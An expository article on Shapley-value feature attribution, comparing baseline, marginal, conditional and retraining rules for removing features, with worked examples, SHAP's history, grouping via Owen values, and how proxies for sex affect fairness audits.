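# Shapley-value feature attribution and how to define the removal of a feature in images, sequences and text

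## What Shapley values are and why they need a rule for absent features

Shapley-value feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and returns a number, such as the likely sale price of a house or the score for the class "cat". A feature is a unit of the input, such as a column of a table, a patch of pixels, a time step or a word. Its attribution is a number that measures how much it contributed to the prediction.

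In a linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \cdots + \beta_d x_d$, feature $i$ adds exactly $\beta_i x_i$ to the total. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this number implicitly compares $x_i$ with zero. Comparing a house with the average house instead requires $\beta_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average of the feature, so a house of average size gets an attribution of zero for its size. In tree ensembles and neural networks, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others, so there is no separate term for each feature. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides up a total when the contributions depend on one another in this way.

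### The Shapley value of a game

A cooperative game consists of a set $D$ of $d$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players, called a coalition. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company, where $v(S)$ is the profit on a day when exactly the employees in $S$ come to work. The problem is to decide how much of the full profit $v(D)$ each employee deserves when each one's usefulness depends on who else comes to work.

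Lloyd Shapley introduced his answer in 1953, according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*. The value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket on the right is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $S$, which is how much the value rises when $i$ joins. The fraction is a weight. If the players walk into a room one at a time in a random order, there are $d!$ possible orders. Player $i$ finds exactly the coalition $S$ in the room if the members of $S$ came first, in any of $|S|!$ orders, and everybody else comes after $i$, in any of $(d-|S|-1)!$ orders. So the weight is the probability that $i$ finds $S$ in the room, and $\phi_i$ is the average amount that $i$ adds on arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described $\phi_i$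 as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other player, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other players.

In a simple game, two players each own a right-hand glove, a third owns a left-hand glove, and a complete pair is worth 1. A right glove adds value only when it arrives second, straight after the left glove. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so each right glove has a Shapley value of 1/6. The left glove completes a pair whenever it doesn't arrive first, so its value is 2/3. Leave-one-out, which scores each player by the value lost when only that player is removed, gives both right gloves zero because removing just one of them still leaves a complete pair.

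Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the value of the full coalition and that of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payment.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the values of two games are summed into one, each player's payment is the sum of the payments from the two games.

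Efficiency distinguishes Shapley values from leave-one-out and from the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition. Both alternatives satisfy the other three conditions, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing*, but their attributions do not in general add up to the total that efficiency requires.

All four conditions concern only the game $v$, so whether they carry over to a prediction model $f$ depends on how one builds $v$ from $f$.

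### From a model to a game

To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and define $v(S)$ as the model's output when only the features in coalition $S$ are present. For the full set $D$ of $d$ features, $v(D) = f(x)$, but the model doesn't define the other $2^d - 1$ values. A house-price model with twenty input columns has no output for a house with only seventeen of them, because the function needs a number in every column. As Chen and colleagues write, "Machine learning models are not coalitional games by default." Shapley values therefore require a removal rule, a procedure that stands in for the absence of the features outside the coalition. Together with $f$ and $x$, this rule determines $v$ and therefore every attribution.

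Covert and colleagues set out two requirements for such a rule. It should return $f(x)$ when all features are present, and its result should not depend on the values of the absent features. The second requirement is easy to break by mistake. Blurring part of a photograph is a popular way to remove it, but a large shape such as a mountain stays visible. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one prediction, also breaks the requirement on tabular data. It replaces a removed category with a draw from the *other* categories, so the replacement still carries information about the original value.

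Four rules cover most of the literature. Write $x_S$ for the values of the present features and $\bar{S}$ for the set of absent ones.

Baseline removal sets the absent features to fixed reference values $b$, such as zero, grey, the average of the column or a mask token:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar{S}}).$$

This takes one model run per coalition and involves no estimation. The analyst only has to choose the baseline $b$, but Chen and colleagues warn that a neutral, uninformative one may not exist.

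Marginal removal draws the absent features from the data without regard to the features that are present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(X_{\bar{S}})}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr].$$

In practice the analyst takes a few hundred rows of training data, overwrites the columns in $S$ with the values from the input under study, runs the model on each row and averages the outputs. A marginal attribution is therefore the average of many baseline attributions, one for each row. The absent features keep their relations to each other but lose their relations to the present ones. Many papers call this rule "interventional". Two similar rules also break the relations among the absent features. The product of marginals draws each absent feature separately from its own column, and uniform removal draws each one uniformly from the range between its lowest and highest values.

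Conditional removal draws the absent features from their distribution *given* the present ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

This approach is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". If the present features describe a house with six bedrooms, the average now covers only floor areas that six-bedroom houses have. The conditional distribution is unknown, and the data seldom contain enough matching rows to estimate it directly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps only one person in the dataset has. Analysts therefore fit a Gaussian distribution, a generative model that fills in the absent features, or a surrogate model, which is trained to predict the original model's output from partial inputs. A shortcut for decision trees is to follow both branches when the tree splits on an absent feature and weight them by how many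 training examples went each way.

The last of the four avoids stand-in values altogether by training a separate model $f_S$ for every coalition, using only the columns in $S$:

$$v(S) = f_S(x_S).$$

If every retrained model were perfect, the result would equal the conditional expectation. Real models aren't perfect, and an explanation built from a thousand retrained models hardly explains the original one. Training a single model from the start on inputs with features removed at random takes less computation and lets the model accept missing features later, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

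Some of these rules coincide in special cases. If the features are statistically independent, conditional and marginal removal give the same $v$. If $f$ is linear, marginal removal gives the same attributions as baseline removal with the column averages as the baseline. Outside these cases the differences can be large. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, explained a model of house prices in King County. For one house with 1,360 square feet of floor space, the attribution to floor space was about −$97,000 under marginal removal and about −$316,000 under conditional removal. Some of that gap may be estimation error in the conditional distribution, and this is only one house, but the rankings of features across the whole test set also changed with the rule.

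### The product of two features

A model with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \cdot x_2$, and take the prediction at $x = (1, 1)$, which is 1. With two players there are only two orders of arrival, so the formula reduces to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr),$$

and likewise for $\phi_2$ with the roles of 1 and 2 exchanged. Baseline removal needs only four runs of the model:

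| Baseline | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $0 \cdot 0 = 0$ | $1 \cdot 0 = 0$ | $0 \cdot 1 = 0$ | $1 \cdot 1 = 1$ | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (0, 1) | $0 \cdot 1 = 0$ | $1 \cdot 1 = 1$ | $0 \cdot 1 = 0$ | $1 \cdot 1 = 1$ | (1, 0) |

With the baseline (0, 0), neither feature alone changes the output, and they split the credit. With the baseline (0, 1), the second feature has the same value whether it is present or absent, so the first feature gets all the credit.

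The second row satisfies symmetry even though the model treats its two inputs identically and both inputs equal 1. In that game player 1 alone is worth 1 and player 2 alone is worth 0, so the players are not symmetric, and the unique fair division is (1, 0). Both rows are consistent with Shapley's theorem, which doesn't determine which game to use.

The freedom to choose a baseline is sometimes useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider an applicant who has been refused a loan. An analyst can choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that all the attribution goes to features the applicant could change, such as having a high school diploma.

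They also use the product to distinguish rules that are easy to confuse. Suppose the data contain only the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. The coalition values are then as follows.

| Removal rule | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |
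| Product of marginals | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | (3/8, 3/8) |

The product of marginals gives weight to the points (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data. This lowers the average prediction from 1/2 to 1/4, so the attributions add up to 3/4 instead of 1/2. Marginal and conditional removal assign different values to a single feature. Under conditional removal, the first feature added gets all the credit, because $x_1 = 1$ already implies $x_2 = 1$, whereas under marginal removal the last one gets it. The two methods give the same attributions in this example after averaging over both orders, but with other models and correlated features the attributions do differ.

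Sundararajan and Najmi trace such surprises to the fact that there are "two functions at work", $f$ and $v$. Under conditional removal, a feature that $f$ doesn't use can still change $v$, and it then receives credit without violating the null-player condition. But not every mismatch between the two functions is a defect. In another of their examples, $f = x_1 + x_2$ and the features are independent, each either 1 or 2. The first feature equals 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. For the input (2, 2), both marginal and conditional removal give the attributions $1-p$ and $1-q$, which differ whenever $p$ and $q$ do. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree, and they seem to be right. The attributions explain why the prediction is above average, and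 a 2 is further above a feature's average when 2s are rarer.

### How SHAP came to mean two things

Researchers introduced different removal rules over time. In 2001, Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin used the Shapley value to divide a linear regression's performance over a whole dataset among its predictors, fitting a separate regression for every subset of them. In 2009, Erik Štrumbelj, Igor Kononenko and a colleague applied the idea to individual predictions, still with one model per subset. A year later, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a single model without retraining and filled in the absent features with uniform draws. In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick used the product of marginals in a framework called Quantitative Input Influence (QII).

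Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined these ideas as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, and proposed Shapley values as the right choice of terms. They chose the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_S]$ as the value function because most models can't handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. Since that expectation is hard to compute, they assumed that the features are independent, which reduces it to the marginal expectation. For models that are also close to linear, they simplified it further to a single run of the model with the absent features set to their averages.

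SHAP has always had both a definition and an approximation, which differ when features depend on each other. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm from the original paper, uses the approximation, which is the marginal version. Covert and colleagues report that this is also the default in the popular shap software package. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation is the correct notion and the definition is the mistake, but others dispute this. *InstaSHAP* (2025) works only with conditional Shapley values, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls them the standard in the field and sets the marginal kind aside. Because usage is still unsettled, readers have to check which removal rule produced the "SHAP values" in a paper.

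The uniqueness theorem in the SHAP paper also needs symmetry as an explicit condition, though the formula doesn't change. Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry is redundant because three properties suffice to single out the Shapley value: local accuracy (essentially efficiency), missingness (a feature missing from the original input gets zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same for every coalition, its attribution must not fall). Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample that always adds the features in the same fixed order. If the model is the product of three features, all equal to 1, the last one added gets all the credit. By their account this rule satisfies all three properties, but it isn't the Shapley value.

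### Removal as one of three choices

SHAP is one of many methods that explain a model by removing features from its input. Covert and colleagues collected 26 such methods and found that three choices are enough to specify each one.

The first choice is the removal rule. The second is the model behaviour to explain, which may be a single prediction, its error, or the error over a whole dataset. The third is the summary, which reduces the values of all the coalitions to something a person can read. A method can score each feature by leave-one-out, compute Shapley values, fit a linear model to the coalition values as LIME does, or select a small set of features that preserves the prediction when all the others are removed.

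| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (images) | baseline of zeros | prediction | leave-one-out |
| Permutation test | marginal | error over the dataset | leave-one-out |
| Kernel SHAP | marginal | prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | conditional | error over the dataset | Shapley value |
| Lipovetsky and Conklin's regression method | separate models | error over the dataset | Shapley value |

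The choices are independent, so any removal rule can be combined with any summary, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing them. The two versions by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, QII, SHAP, Kernel SHAP and the tree-based variant TreeSHAP all explain a single prediction and summarise with the Shapley value, but they use different removal rules. Problems with removal rules can also affect methods that don't use Shapley values. Occlusion, which slides a blank square over a picture and records how the prediction changes, needs a replacement for the missing pixels just as SHAP does.

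### Sampling the coalitions

The Shapley formula uses the values of all $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ features, which means 1,024 coalitions for ten features and about $6 \times 10^{23}$ for the 79 features of a health survey that Chen and colleagues use as a test case. The exact calculation is NP-hard in general, although tree ensembles have a fast exact algorithm under baseline and marginal removal. For other models, people estimate the Shapley values by sampling. The simplest method is to draw a random order of the features, add them one by one and record how much each one changes the value. One pass takes $d + 1$ values of $v$ and gives one marginal contribution for every feature. The contributions always add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, however few orders the analyst draws. Under marginal removal each value of $v$ is itself an average over rows of data, so 100 orders of ten features with 100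 rows each require about 110,000 runs of the model. Kernel SHAP instead draws random coalitions and fits a linear regression to their values, with the weight $(d-1)/\bigl(\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)\bigr)$ on a coalition of size $|S|$. The coefficients approach the Shapley values as the sample grows, and pairing each coalition with its complement, called antithetic sampling, reduces the noise further. When Chen and colleagues compared the samplers on boosted-tree models, using a fixed baseline so that only the sampling error varied, the paired version of Kernel SHAP converged fastest with 10 and with 79 features. With 280 features, the fastest were samplers that draw more samples for the features whose contributions vary most.

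## How removal hides a model's reliance on correlated inputs

When several inputs carry the same information, a model can rely on that information even if one of those inputs has an attribution of zero. If the analyst removes one input, the model may still get the information from another. If the inputs all share the credit, each share may be too small to notice. A model can also infer a person's sex from other columns without reading the column for sex.

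### When a substitute remains

Suppose a model returns 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, so that $f = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$, and we want to explain its prediction at (1, 1) using baseline removal with a baseline of 0. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives both features a score of 0, even though removing both would lower the output to 0. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because it averages over the two orders in which the features can be added, and a feature raises the output by 1 when added first and by 0 when added second.

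Here the function makes the two inputs interchangeable, but the data can do the same. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and have an average of 0, and take the prediction at (1, 1), which is 2. The function uses both inputs, but under conditional removal $x_1 = 1$ implies $x_2 = 1$, so the prediction from the first feature alone is already 2. When leave-one-out removes either feature, conditional removal fills in its value from the other, and the prediction stays at 2.

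| Model and removal rule | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$, baseline 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $x_1 + x_2$, conditional | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| $x_1 + x_2$, marginal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Marginal removal avoids the problem in the sum because it breaks the link between the two columns. Under conditional removal, a more accurate model of the data makes the problem worse because it restores the missing feature more closely. Some published methods still combine conditional removal with leave-one-out. In the catalogue by Covert and colleagues, PredDiff does this for single predictions, and the conditional permutation test does it for the error over a dataset.

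Averaging over coalitions helps because leave-one-out tests each feature only against the coalition of all other features, which includes every substitute. The Shapley value gives that coalition a weight of $1/d$ and spreads the rest over coalitions that lack some or all of the substitutes. A feature with one perfect substitute is added before that substitute in half of all orders. By efficiency, the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the value of the empty coalition, so they cannot all be zero when the two differ.

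*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares the conditions under which the Shapley value and leave-one-out guarantee at least one player a non-zero score. The Shapley value guarantees this if adding a player never lowers the value of a coalition and the game isn't zero everywhere. Leave-one-out guarantees it only if every addition strictly raises the value, which isn't the case in the OR model.

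Without such a condition, the Shapley value can also be 0 for a feature the model uses. Let $f$ return 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with a baseline of 0, each feature raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. Both therefore get a Shapley value of 0, whereas leave-one-out gives both −1. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature relevant to a prediction can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant feature has a non-zero one.

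Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, consider two features that produce a value of 1 together but 0 separately. Removing either one reduces the value to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the value of the output. They study prompts to language models, where every coalition requires another run of the model, and test a compromise that needs fewer runs. It computes Shapley values inside a small window that slides along the prompt, keeping everything outside the window present. If a prompt contains the same fact twice, further apart than the width of the window, one copy is always present when the method removes the other, so the fact can again receive too little credit.

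### What a leave-one-out score of zero is good for

Leave-one-out is useful for measuring whether a feature is necessary given all the others. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, borrow an example from the literature on how people explain events. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Leave-one-out likewise assigns 1 to the temperature and 0 to each mutation. The example has the same structure as the glove game, with the temperature as the left glove, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the outcome this way is at odds with the explanations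 people want.

Necessity is also the right criterion for deciding which columns to drop. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, illustrate this with a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the outcome $Y$, with a unit of fresh noise at each step. The value of a coalition is the variance in $Y$ it explains, which is 1 for $X_1$ alone, 2 for $X_2$ alone and 3 for any coalition containing $X_3$. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. But once $X_3$ is known, the other two columns add nothing, and leave-one-out gives 0, 0 and 1. Zheng and Raskutti propose keeping the random orders of the Shapley value but taking each feature's smallest contribution instead of its average. If a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one, this minimum is zero exactly when the leave-one-out score is zero.

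An analyst can drop both columns that score zero in the chain, but doing so in the OR model destroys the prediction. A leave-one-out score only measures the effect of removing one feature while all the others stay, so the analyst has to recompute the scores after each removal.

### Copies divide the credit

The Shapley value gives the two inputs of the OR model 1/2 each. With $m$ interchangeable inputs, all equal to 1, only the first one added changes the output, so each gets $1/m$. Suppose a model adds the OR of five such inputs to $0.3z$, where $z$ is a separate input equal to 1. Each of the five gets 0.2 and $z$ gets 0.3. A ranking of single features therefore puts $z$ first, even though the five inputs together contribute more than three times as much to the output.

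*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in models with many dependent features. Informative features fall to the bottom of the ranking, below less useful independent ones. The authors, who worked at the lender Discover, point out that US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants which attributes contributed to the decision. A lender that takes its reasons from the top of such a ranking could leave out the most important one.

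It might seem that adding up the shares of the copies would solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues show that it doesn't in general. They start with two features, $A$ and $B$, and add a third feature $C$ that always equals $B$. Under conditional removal, knowing both copies is no better than knowing one of them. Write $\Delta(i, S)$ for the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $S$. In a third of the orders, $A$ arrives before both copies, and in the other two thirds it arrives after at least one of them. $B$ adds something only if it arrives before $C$, either first of all (a third of the orders) or straight after $A$ (a sixth). So

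$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta(A, \emptyset) + \tfrac{2}{3}\Delta(A, \{B\}), \qquad \phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta(B, \emptyset) + \tfrac{1}{6}\Delta(B, \{A\}).$$

Now replace the model by $f'(x_A, x_B) = f(x_A, x_B, x_B)$, which takes only two inputs and uses $B$ wherever the original used $C$. It returns the same output as $f$ for every row of data. Yet with two players, all the weights become 1/2:

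$$\phi'_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(A, \emptyset) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(A, \{B\}), \qquad \phi'_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(B, \emptyset) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(B, \{A\}).$$

Suppose, for example, that $A$ and $B$ are independent, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. At $A = B = 1$ the output is 1, and neither feature has any value without the other. The attributions are (1/2, 1/2) without $C$, the copy of $B$, and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) with it. The copy therefore reduces the total for $B$ and $C$ from 1/2 to 1/3. In an OR model the copy increases this total, from half the attribution to two-thirds. The total stays the same only when $B$ adds as much to the empty coalition as it adds to $A$.

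*What makes you unique?* (2021) derives the same weights of 1/3 and 1/6 for a different game, in which variables help single out a person in a dataset. It gives an email address and a mobile phone number as a realistic pair of near-copies. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) found a similar effect with trained networks. Its experiment added two redundant and two irrelevant features to a synthetic dataset without changing the rule that determines the labels. Summing the SHAP values in the larger model did not recover those of the original model. Some of the difference may come from retraining, since the second network may not have learned the same function as the first.

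Kumar and colleagues apply this to fairness audits. Suppose $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ is a harmless-looking feature that always agrees with it. Two auditors can get different Shapley values for the same function if only one of them counts $C$ as a separate player, and Shapley's four conditions don't determine which auditor is right.

### Grouping features, and the Owen value

The usual reply is to treat correlated features as one player. If $B$ and $C$ always enter and leave a coalition together, the game has two players again, and $A$ and the pair each receive 1/2 under the product model. Grouping also takes less computation, because the number of coalitions depends on the number of groups rather than features.

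The Owen value, from 1977, goes one step further and divides each group's credit among its members. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains it as a Shapley value that uses only those orders in which the members of each group arrive one straight after another. Suppose there are $m$ groups, and feature $i$ belongs to a group $G$ with $g$ members. Let $T$ be a collection of other groups, $Q$ the set of all features in those groups, and $K$ a set of other members of $G$. The Owen value is

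$$\omega_i = \sum_{T} \sum_{K} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{|K|!\,(g-|K|-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl(v(Q \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(Q \cup K)\bigr).$$

The first fraction is the Shapley weight for the order of the groups, and the second is the Shapley weight for the order inside the group. In the product model with groups $\{A\}$ and $\{B, C\}$, the orders that keep $B$ and $C$ together are $ABC$, $ACB$, $BCA$ and $CBA$. $A$ completes the product in two of them, and each copy completes it in one, so the values are 1/2 for $A$ and 1/4 each for $B$ and $C$. Together the copies receive 1/2, the same as $B$ received before $C$ was added.

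Grouping features can also make marginal and conditional removal agree. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that if the groups are statistically independent of each other, the two rules assign the same value to every coalition of whole groups, because the features that are present give no information about the absent ones. If the groups are weakly dependent, the two rules agree approximately. This result applies to the credit given to whole groups, but how that credit is divided within a group can still depend on the removal rule.

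The analyst chooses the groups, and this choice affects the result. Naudot and colleagues note that the Owen value satisfies efficiency and the null-player condition but not symmetry. For example, if an OR model has three interchangeable inputs and the analyst groups the second and third, the values are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first input gets twice as much credit as each of the others only because it is in a group by itself. Naudot and colleagues also warn against comparing scores from different groupings, because each grouping defines a different game. A high group score doesn't show whether the members have a strong joint effect or several of them matter individually.

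Some methods choose the groups automatically. Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster features with the maximal information coefficient, a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relationships. The clustering produces a tree. Someone still has to decide how dependent features must be to form a group, unless the method keeps the whole tree and divides the credit level by level. *ShapBPT* (2026) divides credit this way among image regions, using a hierarchical Owen value.

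*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) merges two sets of features and gives them joint credit if their value together differs from the sum of their separate values by more than a threshold, which the analyst has to set. It would merge the inputs of the OR model, where the separate values add up to 2 and the joint value is 1. The groups depend on the removal rule, since the algorithm would merge the inputs of $x_1 + x_2$ under conditional removal but keep them apart with a baseline of zero. If all the features in a model interact with each other, the method would return a single group with all the credit, which would not show how the features differ in importance.

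Another response uses causal knowledge to decide which copy gets the credit. If $C$ is a consequence of $B$, the analyst can average over only the orders in which $B$ comes before $C$, and $C$ then gets zero. According to Kumar and colleagues, this also gives $A$ and $B$ the same attributions as in the two-feature model. With equal weight on the three remaining orders, however, the product model gives 2/3 to $A$ and 1/3 to $B$, so the claim doesn't seem to hold when features interact. Kumar and colleagues mainly object that the attributions are sensitive to how much causal knowledge the analyst puts in.

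### A sensitive attribute behind a proxy

Suppose $x_1$ records a person's sex as −1 or 1, both equally common, and $x_2$ is a proxy that always equals $x_1$. One model returns $x_1$ and a second returns $x_2$, so they make the same prediction for everyone in the data. Under marginal removal, sex gets all the credit in the first model and none in the second. Under conditional removal, either column alone determines the output, so sex and the proxy each get half the credit in both models.

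Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, showed that this can happen with trained networks. Using records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census, they trained a network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was right for 85% of the test cases, while always predicting the larger class would be right for 76% of the dataset. They compared it with a second network that had the same test accuracy and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Under marginal removal, sex received zero credit in the second network. Under conditional removal, the two networks had similar attributions, and sex received credit in both. An auditor who looked only at the marginal attributions would conclude that the second network's predictions were unrelated to sex, even though they match the first network's for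 almost everyone.

This evidence comes from one dataset and one pair of networks, and the conditional values contain some estimation error because Frye and colleagues trained a generative model to fill in absent features. The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Exact conditional removal averages the model's output only over inputs that can occur in the data, so two models that agree on all of those inputs must get the same attributions. Marginal removal also runs the model on combinations that don't occur, such as a proxy value paired with the wrong sex, where the two models can differ. Frye and colleagues describe conditional attributions as measuring the model's dependence on the information in a feature, rather than on the feature as a term in the formula. They don't accept marginal attributions as a sound measure of the formula either, because a network can behave erratically on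 combinations that were absent from its training data.

There is still a good argument for giving sex an attribution of zero. If changing the sex column alone never changes the output, zero correctly describes how much the function uses that column. Kumar and colleagues report that Merrick and Taly, who defend marginal removal, find it paradoxical to give credit to an input that the function does not use. Janzing and colleagues defend the zero on causal grounds. For the opposing view, Kumar and colleagues cite Adler and co-authors, who want an audit to detect indirect influence because of cases like redlining, in which a neighbourhood stands in for a protected attribute.

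The disagreement is partly about what the audit should measure. The zero attribution for sex correctly indicates that editing the sex column would not change anyone's prediction, but it doesn't show that the model treats men and women alike. Conditional credit for sex doesn't prove discrimination either. If men and women in the data work different hours and the model uses hours worked, sex receives credit whether or not hours are a legitimate reason for the prediction. An auditor can measure how much predictions differ between men and women by comparing the two groups' predictions directly, without choosing a removal rule.

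## Replacing absent features without regard to the rest of the input

Marginal removal replaces the absent features with values from other rows of the data, whether or not those values fit the features that stay. A feature the model doesn't use therefore always gets an attribution of zero. However, the model has to run on artificial inputs that combine parts of different rows, and some of these are unlike anything in its training data.

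### Splicing one row into another

To compute $v(S)$, the analyst copies the input's values for the features in $S$ into each row of a background sample, then averages the model's outputs on these mixed inputs, called splices. Baseline removal is the same procedure with a background sample of one row.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives an example simple enough to work by hand. A moving company's model scores job applicants by whether they are male and whether they lift well. It returns 1 for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, 10% are women who don't, and none are women who do.

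Suppose we want to explain the score of 1 for a man who lifts well. For the coalition that contains only lifting, every splice keeps "good at lifting" and takes its sex from a background row, which is male nine times out of ten, so $v(\{\text{lifting}\}) = 0.9$. Similarly, $v(\{\text{sex}\}) = 0.5$ and $v(\emptyset) = 0.5$. The attributions are 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting.

These figures are averages of the baseline attributions for each kind of background applicant, weighted by its share of the data.

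| Background applicant | Share of data | Score | Attribution to sex | Attribution to lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, lifts badly | 10% | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Man, lifts badly | 40% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man, lifts well | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A marginal attribution is an average over background rows, so it has an ordinary standard error. With 100 random rows, the attribution of 0.05 to sex has a standard error of 0.015, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.08. Merrick and Taly recommend reporting such intervals, which earlier methods left out.

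### How the background changes the question

Merrick and Taly read each row of the table as the answer to a different question. If we ask why this man scored 1 when a woman who lifts badly scored 0, sex and lifting share the credit equally. If we compare him with men who lift badly, lifting gets all the credit. The figure for sex in the bottom row is low because 90% of the applicants are men, so being male hardly sets him apart from the average applicant. An auditor who used that figure, 0.05, to measure how much the model favours men would badly underestimate the bias.

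With the whole dataset as background, the attributions explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no real case with that average to compare the prediction with. Here the average score is 0.5, but every applicant scores either 0 or 1.

A single baseline makes the comparison explicit, but it can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues show that a baseline of all zeros gives odd results in a linear model because the meaning of zero depends on how the data is coded. If a column records women as 0 and men as 1, a woman's attribution for that column is zero, and swapping the codes makes it non-zero. Using the column averages as the baseline avoids this problem.

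Sundararajan and Najmi give the strongest formal case for baseline removal. In place of Shapley's conditions on the game $v$, they state five conditions on the model $f$ itself:

- An input that $f$ doesn't use gets zero.
- The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Changing the units or zero point of a feature, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, has no effect as long as the baseline changes with it.
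- If $f$ never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution.
- If $f$ treats two inputs alike, and they have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal attributions.

Apart from some technical restrictions, Shapley values with baseline removal are the only attributions that meet all five. Marginal removal averages over many baselines, so it also meets the first four. It meets the last only if the background distribution is also symmetric in the two inputs, and the moving company's data are not.

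The theorem takes the baseline as given, so it provides no basis for choosing one. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that baseline removal matches conditional removal arbitrarily closely under a constructed distribution. In one such distribution, the features are independent and each almost always takes its baseline value, which would be unrealistic for most datasets.

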